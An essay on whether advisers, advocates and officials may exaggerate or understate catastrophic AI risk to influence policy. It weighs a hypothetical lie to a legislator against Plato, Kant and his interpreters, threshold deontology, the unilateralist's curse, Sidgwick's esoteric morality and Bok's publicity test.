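# Noble lies and strategic dishonesty in communicating catastrophic AI risk

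## The question, the speakers and the kinds of dishonesty

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Scientists, campaigners, executives and officials argue in public about how large this risk is, and they often accuse one another of saying more, or less, than they believe. A noble lie is a falsehood that people tell the public because they think it serves the public's good. Some exaggeration can seem a minor wrong if the survival of the species is at stake, while an official who fears panic may decide to play the risk down.

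Suppose a legislator asks an adviser how likely an AI catastrophe is, shortly before a vote on a bill to restrict the most powerful AI systems. The adviser believes the chance is about 10% and thinks that is ample reason to vote for the bill. But the legislator may well hear "10%" as "probably fine", so the adviser considers answering 50%.

### How large the risk is, and why nobody can check

One route to catastrophe is loss of control. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They call its likelihood uncertain and its potential severity extreme. They also note that some researchers find such outcomes implausible, because they expect AI never to acquire the necessary abilities or expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

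Estimates of the risk range from effectively zero to 99.9%. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how probable it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%. Among well-known individuals, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 20% for Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, 50% for Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that the AI pioneer Yann LeCun puts the figure at effectively zero. These estimates are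 not all comparable, because many people give no time frame and may use "doom" to mean either extinction or disempowerment.

The adviser's 10% is a reasonable figure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

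Discussion does not bring the two camps together either. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes an earlier exercise in which worried specialists, who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, worked with sceptics, mostly people with strong forecasting records, who put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its view much. *Why do Experts Disagree* offers a partial explanation: the experts least familiar with the ideas of AI safety were also the least concerned. This could be because learning about AI safety makes people worry more, or because people who are already worried are more likely to study it.

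Disagreement this wide makes it easy to present figures misleadingly. A speaker can quote the researchers' mean of 16% to alarm an audience or their median of 5% to reassure it, and both figures accurately report the same survey. A speaker can also mislead with the 2026 forecasts by leaving out their assumption about the pace of progress.

It also makes the bending hard to detect. If a weather forecaster keeps announcing a 50% chance of rain while believing 10%, anyone who records the weather will notice within a season. A catastrophe of this kind happens once or not at all, so there is no such record to check. The adviser's 50% would match the published view of serious people. It would be dishonest only because the adviser does not share that view, and the legislator has no way to know that. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) observes that most political leaders are also badly placed to follow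 the technical questions themselves. Asking a chatbot would not help much. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, with far less spread than among the human experts, but he thinks the models are probably repeating published polls and other human writing. A legislator who relied on them could wrongly conclude that the experts agree.

### Who speaks, and what they gain

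Advocates, meaning the campaigners and organisations that press governments to act, gain attention, donations and urgency by giving a high estimate of the risk, and a hearing by giving a low one. Leahy and Gabe, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe conversations with AI safety people, investors, politicians and others about halting the development of human-level AI. They report that too many of these people would welcome a halt but think it infeasible, and so tone down what they say, short of outright lies. These people fear that voicing a belief that sounds extreme would reduce their influence over feasible measures. Leahy and Gabe have a side in the argument and give no count, but the calculation will be familiar to anyone who has worked in a lobby.

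Researchers can attract funding and readers to their field by warning of danger. They can also lose standing among colleagues by warning too loudly, and those who build the technology have careers in it. How far these motives sway AI researchers is largely guesswork. A temptation they face as a group is better supported. Lepoutre (2025) points out in *Educational Falsehoods* that disagreement among scientists lowers their credibility with the public. Scientists therefore gain by sounding more united than they are.

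Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, attract the most suspicion. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from one of them, Anthropic, and accused it and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Some critics saw even this as a kind of advertising. Ough (2026), in *Welcome to the AI doom wars*, sets out their theory that alarm excites investors and leads to regulation, which the established companies can shape until newcomers cannot afford to compete. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, spoke of a "psy op". The theory offers a motive for exaggeration but doesn't show that anyone disbelieved the warning. Companies also have reasons to understate the risk, since they have products to sell and regulation to avoid. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have incentives to withhold important information. The same firm may want to impress investors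 with the power of its models while reassuring regulators that it has them firmly under control.

Advocates and companies overlap more than they appear to. Parker Thayer, a critic quoted by Ough, points out that Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who fund networks of people warning about AI, are also investors in Anthropic. According to Ough, they say they invested in order to steer the company.

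Governments may overstate a threat to justify new powers, budgets and secrecy, or understate it to protect investment and excuse past inaction. Officials may also understate a threat for well-meaning reasons. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Anthony Fauci, then director of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, deliberately played down how well masks work. According to Lepoutre, Fauci later explained that he did this partly to save masks for health workers.

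### Plato's medicine

Plato thought that, of these speakers, only the government may lie. In the *Republic* (translated by Paul Shorey in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates designs an ideal city, and at 389b–c he compares falsehood to a medicine, useless to the gods but sometimes useful to human beings. He argues that just as only physicians should handle medicines, only rulers should handle falsehood, and they may lie to enemies or citizens for the good of the city. For a private citizen to lie to the rulers is, he says, worse than for a patient to deceive a doctor or a sailor to mislead the pilot about the state of the ship.

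The noble lie comes later, at 414b–415d. Socrates wants a single story that will persuade the rulers if possible, and otherwise the rest of the city. In the story, the citizens only dreamed their upbringing and actually grew inside the earth. The earth is their mother, so they must defend the land and treat one another as brothers. The god who made them mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually have the same metal as their parents, but not always, so rulers must demote their own children who turn out to be iron or brass and promote craftsmen's children who turn out to be gold. An oracle foretells that the city will fall under a guardian of iron or brass. Socrates is reluctant to tell this story. His companion Glaucon doubts that the first generation would believe it, though he thinks their descendants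 might.

Scholars still disagree about the purpose of the lie. Barney (2022), in *The Ethics and Politics of the 'Noble Lie'*, rejects the closest thing to a standard interpretation, which is that the story addresses the working class and is meant to manufacture its consent to being ruled. She has a point, since Socrates wants the rulers to believe the story first and its chief command applies to them. Translators also disagree about whether the Greek word means "lie" here, and some prefer "falsehood" or "fiction".

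Plato's argument does little to justify the adviser's dishonesty. Plato's physician knows what the drug does, whereas nobody knows how large the AI risk is. An adviser who tells a legislator 50% without believing it is also a subordinate deceiving a ruler, which Plato condemns.

### Lies, and things short of lies

Philosophers have no agreed definition of lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional one, in which a liar tells another person something the liar believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. Some philosophers drop the intention to deceive and require instead that the speaker vouch for the statement. This would explain why two hardened negotiators may not be lying when both misstate their final price and each knows that the other is doing the same. A workable definition that draws on both views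 is that lying means saying what one believes to be false, as if it were true, to someone entitled to take it as sincere. A legislator who asks an adviser for an estimate is clearly entitled to take the answer as sincere.

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, not on whether the statement is true. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a story by Jean-Paul Sartre in which a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By bad luck, the comrade is there. Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. The adviser's 50% would likewise be a lie even if AI later proved to be that dangerous. A researcher who believes the risk is 99% and says so is honest, even if the figure is wrong.

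Misleading is deliberately causing a false belief without saying anything one believes is false. In a stock example, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him last night. Some philosophers would count her reply as a lie, but the usual view is that it is deception without lying.

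Withholding means keeping back something one knows. On the traditional definition, a lie requires a statement, so staying silent is not lying unless the parties have agreed to use silence as a signal. Much withholding deceives no one, as when an official openly declines to discuss a secret. According to *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, withholding becomes deception when the uninformed person draws a false conclusion, and it is deliberate deception when the silent party wants that to happen.

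Shading is stating a risk as somewhat higher or lower than one believes it to be, by choice of figure, wording or emphasis. It deserves its own name because it is easy to do and to deny, though it overlaps with the other kinds of dishonesty. If the adviser says "my estimate is 15%", that is a small lie. Quoting the survey's mean and leaving out the median, in the hope that the legislator will take 16% for the typical answer, is misleading.

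Masking disagreement is presenting a group's view as more united than it is. Lepoutre gives the example of a scientific panel on rising sea levels in which one member, whose estimate is far from everyone else's, lets the majority figure stand as the panel's position. Nobody has said that the panel was unanimous, but the public will assume it was, and the panel could easily have reported the range of estimates. Speakers can also hide disagreement without meaning to. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement by AI experts warning of extinction. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, responded that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war. *Making AI Inevitable* objects that he presented experts as united on a question that deeply divides them, though nothing suggests that he intended to deceive.

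Framing is choosing which true aspect of a matter to stress and what words to use. "A 10% chance of catastrophe" and "a 90% chance of avoiding one" express the same estimate. Every speaker has to use some frame, so framing cannot be dishonest in itself. It becomes misleading when a speaker picks a frame to make the audience believe something the speaker thinks is false.

All science communication simplifies. Lepoutre does not consider an inaccuracy dishonest if the speaker flags it, for instance by first saying "this is a gross simplification", or if everybody present recognises it. Whether they recognise it depends on the audience. Modellers know that a single figure for global temperature leaves out regional differences, but a legislator may not. The adviser could simplify honestly by saying "Roughly one in ten, though a single number hides a lot".

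### What else the adviser could say

Suppose the adviser shrinks from saying 50% and looks for something gentler. Each of the following answers avoids that lie.

| Answer | Kind | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Many experts say 50%." | Misleading | Some do, but half the researchers in the 2023 survey said 5% or less, and the legislator will probably assume that the adviser agrees with the 50%. |
| "It could happen any day." | Shading | The wording puts a bare possibility in place of a probability and makes the danger sound closer than the adviser thinks it is. |
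| "I would rather not give a figure." | Withholding | The legislator knows that the adviser is keeping something back, so the refusal need not deceive. |
| "The experts agree that the danger is grave." | Masking disagreement | The experts do not agree, and the adviser knows it. |
| "One in ten. Would you board an aircraft with those odds?" | Framing | The figure is the adviser's own, and the comparison adds force in plain view. |

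Small changes can move an answer from one row to another. "Nobody can put a figure on it" is a lie if the adviser has a figure, though it sounds like a modest refusal. "It could happen any day" is also a lie if the adviser is sure that no existing system could do this. Even the aircraft comparison can mislead if the adviser's 10% covers the rest of the century and the legislator is thinking of next year.

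An adviser who knows that 50% would be a lie must still decide whether to say it. Immanuel Kant held that one may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding, so his rule would also forbid lying to a legislator. Do the stakes permit the lie anyway? Would hearing 50% instead of 10% change the legislator's vote? How much would the lie harm the adviser, and everyone else who warns about AI, if it came out? Could the adviser win the same vote honestly by explaining why a 10% chance is already far too high?

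## Deciding whether a lie to prevent a catastrophe can be right

Most people would lie to save a life, and would think badly of anyone who refused. If saving one life can justify a lie, saving eight billion should too, so the adviser would be justified in saying 50%. Philosophers have argued for centuries about whether this reasoning works. They return most often to a short dispute in 1797 between Kant and Benjamin Constant, a French politician and author.

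### The murderer's question

Constant complained that a "German philosopher" thought it a crime to lie to a murderer who is chasing our friend and asks whether the friend is hiding in our house. He argued that society would be impossible if people took the duty to tell the truth that strictly. In his view, the duty to tell the truth depends on the listener's right to it. Nobody has a right to a truth that harms others, so the murderer has no right to an honest answer.

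Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant’s ‘murderer at the door’*, points out that Kant had never published the view that Constant attributed to him. The example of the murderer at the door was much older than Kant or Constant, and eighteenth-century philosophers used it much as philosophers now use the trolley problem. Kant nevertheless accepted the attribution and defended the strict view in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

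Kant thought the phrase "a right to the truth" made no sense, because truth is not a possession that one can grant to one person and refuse to another. Speakers do control whether they say what they believe, and Kant held that everyone owes this truthfulness to everyone. He conceded that the lie does not wrong the murderer, who has no right to force an answer. But he thought it wrongs humanity in general, because the liar helps make people stop believing statements, and every contractual right depends on people believing them.

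Kant also argued that a liar can be blamed for the consequences of the lie. Suppose the householder lies that the friend is out, but the friend has in fact slipped out unseen, and the murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant says a court could justly hold the householder responsible, since neighbours might have caught the murderer searching the house if the householder had told the truth. On Kant's view, a householder who tells the truth is not responsible for what happens next. Even if the friend dies as a result, the harm is an accident and the householder has not wronged him.

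Kant's argument about contracts is poor. One lie to an armed man does not stop people from making contracts, and Timmermann, who worked on the essay for nearly 25 years, calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically". Kant's argument about blame is lopsided, since he holds the liar but not the truth-teller responsible for bad luck. Still, his story of the friend in the street is useful to the adviser because it shows that a person who lies to bring about a result relies on beliefs that may be wrong. If they are wrong, the lie can cause the death it was meant to prevent.

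### What Kant's successors make of the case

Korsgaard (1986) argues in *The Right to Lie* that Kant's theory leaves room for lying to the murderer. She considers two versions of his supreme moral principle. Under the Formula of Universal Law, people may act only on a policy that everybody could follow. Most lies fail this test because they work only while most people are honest. If everybody who needed cash made false promises to repay it, lenders would stop believing the promises. But Korsgaard imagines a murderer who conceals his purpose and assumes that the householder takes him for an ordinary caller. He would expect an honest answer even in a world where everybody lied to murderers, so the lie would still work and the test does not rule it out.

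The Formula of Humanity forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out any act that the other person could not possibly agree to. A lie deceives only someone who doesn't know it is a lie, so that person has no chance to agree to it. On her reading, the formula therefore forbids every lie, even the kindest.

Korsgaard reconciles the two formulas with a two-level theory, modelled on John Rawls's account of justice, in which the principles for a just society differ from those for dealing with injustice on the way to one. The Formula of Humanity is the standard for ordinary life. When following it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and the Formula of Universal Law remains as a limit that nobody may cross. The householder may then lie, and has good reason to, because the friend needs help and self-respect forbids letting a murderer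 exploit one's honesty.

This permission depends on the murderer's methods rather than his aims. The householder may deceive him because he is deceiving the householder. Timmermann finds it odd to allow lies to a sly murderer but not to a frank one, since in the traditional versions the murderer storms in with his sword drawn. Korsgaard answers that one should refuse to tell a frank murderer anything, and may lie if he forces an answer. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* disputes an earlier step, arguing that the Formula of Universal Law forbids the lie as well.

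Whoever is right about the murderer, Korsgaard's theory does not justify the adviser's lie. The legislator has asked an open question for an obvious and proper purpose, so there is no deception to resist. The lie also fails the test of universal law. If every adviser multiplied the risk by five to win votes, legislators would learn to divide the estimates by five, and the exaggeration would stop working. Korsgaard's defense of lying to a liar would not apply even if company lobbyists had already misled the legislator in the other direction, because the adviser would be lying to the lobbyists' victim.

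Varden (2010), in *Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door... One More Time*, argues that readers have mistaken the subject of Kant's essay, which is how a court should treat the householder who lies to the murderer, rather than what a good person would do. On her reading, Kant's legal theory protects each person's freedom to pursue their own ends, and mere words seldom take that freedom away, because the listener may choose not to believe them. A lie therefore wrongs a particular person only in special cases, such as defamation or a dishonest contract, so the murderer has no complaint against the householder.

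Varden argues that the liar is liable for what follows because he has supplied the false picture on which somebody else acts, which makes him a co-author of the result. In her example, a person gives a stranger false directions into a dangerous neighbourhood, where a robber attacks the stranger. The liar never intended the robbery but shares responsibility for it. By contrast, a householder who answers truthfully has stayed out of the matter, and a court may not punish people for that.

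Varden's reading makes Kant less monstrous, though partly by leaving the ethical question open. It also makes the adviser's position worse than the householder's. Varden holds that a lie told to or by a public official acting in that role wrongs everyone, and that the state may punish it. Officials who lie about their work replace the public's judgment with their own, which she considers a form of corruption. She makes no such objection to lying to a Nazi officer, because the Nazi regime denied people's basic rights and so was never a public authority in Kant's sense. A legislator deciding how to vote in a working democracy is the kind of official she has in mind.

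Shiffrin (2019), in *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech*, takes a third approach, arguing that people need sincere speech to know one another's minds and to settle conflicts without force. If people accepted a liar's motive as a good reason for speaking, it would be irrational to trust speakers at all, so the lie is wrong even if nobody ever finds out. But she allows for what she calls justified suspended contexts, where there is good reason not to presume that speakers are sincere. Polite remarks to a nervous guest are an everyday case. The murderer's question is another, because anyone who willingly told him where the friend was would be an accomplice to the killing. No decent person could do that, so he cannot presume that the answer he gets is sincere.

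Shiffrin allows the householder to give the murderer a false answer about where the friend is, but she does not claim that the murderer has forfeited his right to the truth. She doubts that anyone can forfeit that right on matters that bear on their own moral recovery, even where a lie would deter them from doing harm. Simpson, in a review of her book *Speech Matters*, explains that the permission is narrow. The householder may not invent an elaborate story or pretend to help the murderer while working against him.

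On Shiffrin's account, it is plainly wrong for an adviser to lie to a legislator about AI risk. Giving an honest estimate is the adviser's job, and the legislator has every reason to presume the adviser is sincere. An honest estimate also doesn't make anyone an accomplice to wrongdoing.

Simpson thinks she is too strict. He accepts that lies damage the trust communities depend on, and that this is a strong reason not to lie, but he thinks an emergency can override it. He observes that people manage to rebuild relations with those who have been violent to them, so presumably they can do the same with those who have lied to them. This is persuasive, and it leaves the question of how bad an emergency must be to justify a lie.

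### How large the stakes must be

Threshold deontology is the view that a moral rule binds until the harm of keeping it passes some high level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* illustrates it with torture. If the threshold is between two lives and a thousand, torturing an innocent person is forbidden to save two others but permissible to save a thousand. In some versions, the threshold is higher for graver wrongs. Lying is usually a lesser wrong than torture, so in these versions it should take fewer lives to justify a lie. A lie certain to save eight billion people would pass any threshold anyone has seriously proposed.

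The alternative to a threshold is to follow Kant, who endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish". Few people can accept that when the world really might perish, which is the main attraction of a threshold. But it is hard to say where the threshold should be. If a thousand lives are enough, why not 900? Someone one life short of the threshold would also seem to have a perverse reason to pull another person into danger, so that the forbidden act would become permissible and could rescue everybody. Korsgaard adds that if very bad consequences excuse a lie, it is hard to explain why slightly bad ones don't.

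The adviser also cannot be sure that the catastrophe will happen or that the lie would prevent it. One approach is to treat breaking a moral rule as equivalent to losing a certain number of lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a model in which a rule against killing gives way only when at least 1,000 lives are at stake. The model treats killing one person as 1,000 times as bad as letting one die, then weights every outcome by its probability. The same method can be applied to lying, with 1,000 lives as a purely illustrative figure.

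Suppose that hearing 50% rather than 10% has a one in ten chance of changing the legislator's vote, that this vote has a one in a hundred chance of deciding the bill, and that the bill would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a thousand. Multiplying these invented figures shows that the lie lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that saves 8,000 lives in expectation, meaning on average over many such gambles. This is eight times the illustrative threshold, so the lie looks permissible and perhaps even obligatory.

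But the calculation assumes that the lie can only help. A frightened legislator might support a hasty amendment that makes matters worse, or the bill might let less careful developers abroad take the lead. If the lie were discovered, the legislator might also stop listening to honest warnings. Suppose, for simplicity, that the lie either lowers the risk by one in a million or raises it by the same amount. The expected number of lives saved is then 8,000 multiplied by the chance that the lie lowers the risk minus the chance that it raises it.

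| Chance that the lie helps | Chance of equal harm | Expected lives saved | Passes a threshold of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 8,000 | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | 1,600 | Yes |
| 55% | 45% | 800 | No |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | No |
| 45% | 55% | −800 | No |

The lie passes only if its chance of helping is above 56.25%. Nobody understands the politics of AI well enough to tell a 55% chance from a 45% chance, yet that difference decides whether the lie would be expected to save 800 lives or lose 800. Larger stakes do not help, because they multiply the possible harm as much as the possible benefit, so at even odds the expected number of lives saved is zero however many people are at risk.

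The adviser must also subtract the good an honest answer would do. If clearly explaining why 10% is alarming would do three-quarters as much good as the lie, a lie that was certain to help would save only 2,000 more lives in expectation than the honest answer. If the lie had a 45% chance of doing harm, its expected value would fall to 800 lives, and the honest answer might well be better.

Some readers will distrust any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number, and with reason, because such arguments would excuse almost anything. Anyone who works on AI policy could claim a one-in-a-million influence on the outcome, so the rule against lying would hardly ever bind the people whose honesty matters most here. Philosophers call the view that a large enough prize can justify a gamble, however small the chance of winning, fanaticism. But ignoring very small probabilities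 also causes problems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that small risks add up, so a person who ignores each of them can end up accepting a large one. The small probability alone is therefore not a good enough reason to reject the adviser's case. The stronger objection is that the adviser has so little idea whether the lie would do good or harm.

### Where the comparison with the murderer fails

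The householder deceives a wrongdoer to protect his victim. The adviser would deceive a legislator, who is one of the people the lie is meant to protect and who decides on behalf of many others. Someone in the AI business could be in the householder's position, such as an engineer who tells an armed thief that a dangerous system's files are in another building. Most of the arguments for lying to the murderer would apply to the engineer, but almost none would apply to the adviser.

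The householder can also see the sword. He may be mistaken about where his friend is, as Kant's story shows, but he has little doubt that the murderer will kill his friend if he finds him. The adviser, by contrast, thinks there is a 90% chance that no catastrophe will happen, and can't be sure that this bill would prevent one if it were coming.

The cases also differ in timing. The murderer will act within minutes, before anybody can fetch help or reason with him. The vote is also soon, but the danger may be years or decades away, and a legislature that votes badly this month can vote again. The adviser can send a memo, suggest an amendment or come back next session with better evidence.

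A householder is unlikely to face a second murderer, but other legislators will ask the adviser the same question, and the first will ask it again. Each time, the adviser must repeat the 50% or explain why it has changed. If each telling carried an independent 1% chance of exposure, 200 tellings would carry an 87% chance. A series of lies can also be wrong even if each looks acceptable by itself, so an adviser who asks only whether each lie is worth it makes a mistake. *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives a parallel in which two skiers are each about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group by shooting the skier, but doesn't know whether the skiers are murderers or merely careless. The risk of killing an innocent person may be tolerable for each shot but too high for the two together.

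Finally, the householder cannot keep quiet. Kant confined his argument to statements that a person cannot avoid making, and Timmermann explains that the murderer forces a yes or no by threatening to kill the householder too. Korsgaard adds that a refusal would almost certainly give the friend away, because people normally answer such questions. Nobody is threatening the adviser, who would lose some influence over one vote by refusing. The adviser can offer a range, say "one in ten, and here is why that frightens me", or decline to give a figure.

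The adviser's case therefore resembles the murderer's in the size of the stakes but in very little else. The adviser should give the honest figure. Kant, Korsgaard, Varden and Shiffrin would all forbid the lie, and a threshold deontologist could allow it only by trusting a forecast that the adviser is in no position to make.

### When many people face the same choice

The adviser is also one of hundreds of people who brief politicians about AI, any of whom could decide that the moment has come to exaggerate. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) studies situations in which several well-meaning people can each take a step that affects all the others. In one of its examples, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV and must decide whether to publish what they know. If each scientist acts on personal judgment, the one most optimistic about publishing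 decides for the whole group. Such steps therefore happen more often than they should. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

Suppose a lie about AI risk would do harm, and ten people are in a position to tell it. Each has only a 10% chance of mistaking it for a helpful lie. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, which leaves a 65% chance that at least one of them tells it. If the ten agreed to act only on a majority vote, the chance of six or more making the mistake would be about one in 7,000.

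These figures assume that the ten make their mistakes independently. People who warn about AI tend to read the same papers and go to the same conferences, so their errors probably overlap. If they all made the same mistakes, the chance that anyone told the harmful lie would fall to 10%, but whenever one of them told it, all ten would, so a vote among them would not prevent it.

*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the published version of the argument, proposes a principle that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that sensible people already take others' restraint as evidence, and so make the mistake less often than the simple model predicts. It grants that a majority vote would still do far better. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting alone, and notes that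 Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle.

History may well favour people who act alone, but lying is a poor example of what is good about them. A whistleblower or a dissenting scientist gives other people information they can check and dispute, while a liar stops them from checking. An adviser who believes the risk is 10% but is tempted to say 50% should at least ask why equally worried people with the same belief still say 10%. They may lack courage, but they may also have noticed a danger that the adviser has missed.

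### The best case for lying

Someone who still thinks that a lie could be required can reasonably reply that these differences from the murderer's case make justified lies rare, but not impossible. Suppose that a company will switch on a new system tonight, and an adviser has overwhelming evidence that it will kill everyone. One official can stop it, but she will act only if she is convinced that the risk is at least 50%. The true risk is even higher, but she will not believe it because she cannot follow the evidence. The adviser can persuade her only by inventing a simpler danger. If the adviser refuses to lie, eight billion people will die, including the official, who would surely rather have heard the lie.

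In a case like this, the lie is right, and probably a duty. A strict Kantian can object that what the official would have preferred doesn't matter, since she had no chance to choose, but few people will think that reason enough to let her die along with everyone else.

A defender of lying can also argue that demanding confidence before telling a lie is a bias towards doing nothing, since honest answers have unpredictable effects too. If the adviser has real grounds for thinking that a lie is 60% likely to help, then telling the truth to keep a clean conscience gives up 1,600 expected lives, when many people have lied to save one life and had a clear conscience about it.

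This is the hardest argument to answer, and pointing out that the future is uncertain does not answer it. But the 60% is an estimate by the person who wants to tell the lie, who has usually shown it to nobody able to correct it and who may be the one in ten who has misjudged. It must also still be 60% after allowing for everything an honest answer could have done. Grounds solid enough to pass both tests would normally be worth showing to the legislator, and an adviser who can show them has no need to say 50%.

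## Deciding whether the public may be deceived for its own good

An adviser who lies to the legislator by saying 50% cannot explain why, because the lie would then stop working. Anyone who thinks the lie is right must therefore believe that some acts are right only while they stay secret. The Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick defended that belief in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), and philosophers still argue about his version of it.

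### A morality that has to stay secret

Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he thought the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. Utilitarians usually want people to tell the truth and keep promises, since everyone is better off when these habits are strong. Sometimes an exception would do more good, but publicly allowing it might weaken the habit in people who would abuse it. In passages from a textbook that went through seven editions, reprinted in Pomona College's *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, Sidgwick concludes that it can be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach some people what it would be wrong to teach others. He admits that ordinary people reject this idea, but he thinks it useful that they do, so he believes the idea that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay fairly secret.

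Philosophers call such a morality esoteric. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and live by it. Voiron and Puumala (2025) discuss the modern case of climate change. One person's emissions may do too little harm to be wrong under a theory that looks only at consequences, but the climate would benefit if everyone believed such emissions were wrong.

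Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's view "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He pictured a small class that works out what is best, while the people it governs follow simpler rules without learning the reasons for them. He also doubted that anyone could live this way. Williams argues in *The point of view of the universe* (2009) that the theory requires people to separate their reasons for a moral rule from the dispositions that make up their character. An adviser who regards honesty as a useful habit, to be dropped whenever deception seems to produce better results, will find it hard to be honest the rest of the time.

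Sidgwick's best-known defenders are Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2013), in *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of a paper they published in English in 2010. They argue that Sidgwick's conclusion follows if consequences alone make acts right, because publicity changes an act's consequences. People may still disapprove of secret exceptions, and it may be good that they do, but their disapproval does not prove that a particular exception is wrong. In his reply, *Publicity in morality*, Brad Hooker acknowledges that they see strong reasons for openness in most circumstances.

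Their logic is sound for anyone who accepts that only consequences matter. It does not help the adviser much, because Sidgwick permits deception only when it can reasonably be expected to stay secret, and a surprising figure given to a politician before a contested vote is likely to be repeated. Sidgwick also reserved his exceptions for people enlightened enough to handle them, so the adviser would have to claim to be more enlightened than a legislator whose job is to make the decision.

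Singer's career suggests another drawback. He wrote in 2002 that one ought to preach a less demanding standard of charity if preaching a very demanding one leads people to give less. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, treats Singer's public moderation as a noble lie and says a later interview confirmed it. Whether or not Caplan's reading is fair, readers who know Singer has defended esoteric morality have a reason to wonder which of his public statements he believes.

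### Bok's publicity test

Sissela Bok's *Lying* (1978) begins with a very strong presumption against lying, which *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life* calls the Principle of Veracity. To overcome it, a would-be liar must first look for an honest alternative and then weigh the moral reasons on each side. The final step, the publicity test, is to ask whether reasonable people, including those being lied to, would accept those reasons if they heard them stated openly.

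Under this test, the public must be able to accept the policy of deception, but nobody has to announce each lie in advance. Police forces use unmarked cars, for example, and drivers can debate and accept the practice without knowing which cars belong to the police.

Bok thinks this imagined audience is necessary because liars are poor judges of their own lies. They overrate their motives and the good they expect to do, and they overlook honest alternatives. They also underestimate the harm, because they consider the effect on the person they deceive but forget the damage to general trust, to their own habits and to the behaviour of people who copy them. WWURA's *Lying*, a review of the book, quotes her remark that liars want to be free-riders, gaining from lies without the risk of being lied to. Small lies can also lead to larger ones. A review in The New York Review of Books gives her example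 of doctors who get used to deceiving patients with placebos in treatment and may go on to deceive them in experiments.

To test the 50% claim, the adviser has to state it as a policy, such as "Advisers may multiply their estimate of a danger by five when they think a bill is important and fear that the true figure will not persuade." Opponents of the bill would reject this policy. Its supporters should reject it too, because the same reasoning would allow a company lobbyist who believes 10% to say 2%. The adviser would be furious at that lobbyist, which illustrates Bok's point about free-riders.

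Legislators would still have reason to reject the policy if it covered only threats to human survival, though that limit would make it more respectable. They might well allow officials to lie about where the army stores its vaccines, since they can vote sensibly without knowing, but a false estimate of AI risk, such as the 50%, would keep them from voting sensibly on AI. They would also have to let each adviser decide alone which threats qualify, and people who work on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI can each make a case for theirs.

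In *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, Eggleston (2013) argues that the usual arguments for publicity conditions fail. But he is discussing a requirement on moral theories, and a theory could be true even if few people ought to believe it. Bok's test can still serve as a check on judgment. Even a convinced utilitarian has good reason to use it if they know that liars tend to misjudge their own lies.

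### Whether experts are different

Most people who write about the question deny that experts' greater knowledge entitles them to deceive the public. After Fauci played down masks, the physician Vinay Prasad insisted that scientists and health officials must always tell the scientific truth. Lepoutre also quotes the political theorist Zeynep Pamuk, who says scientists should refrain from "noble lies; all lies, really". Her main reason is that people who catch experts deceiving them will stop believing them. She would rather have scientists publish their disagreements and uncertainties and let the public debate them.

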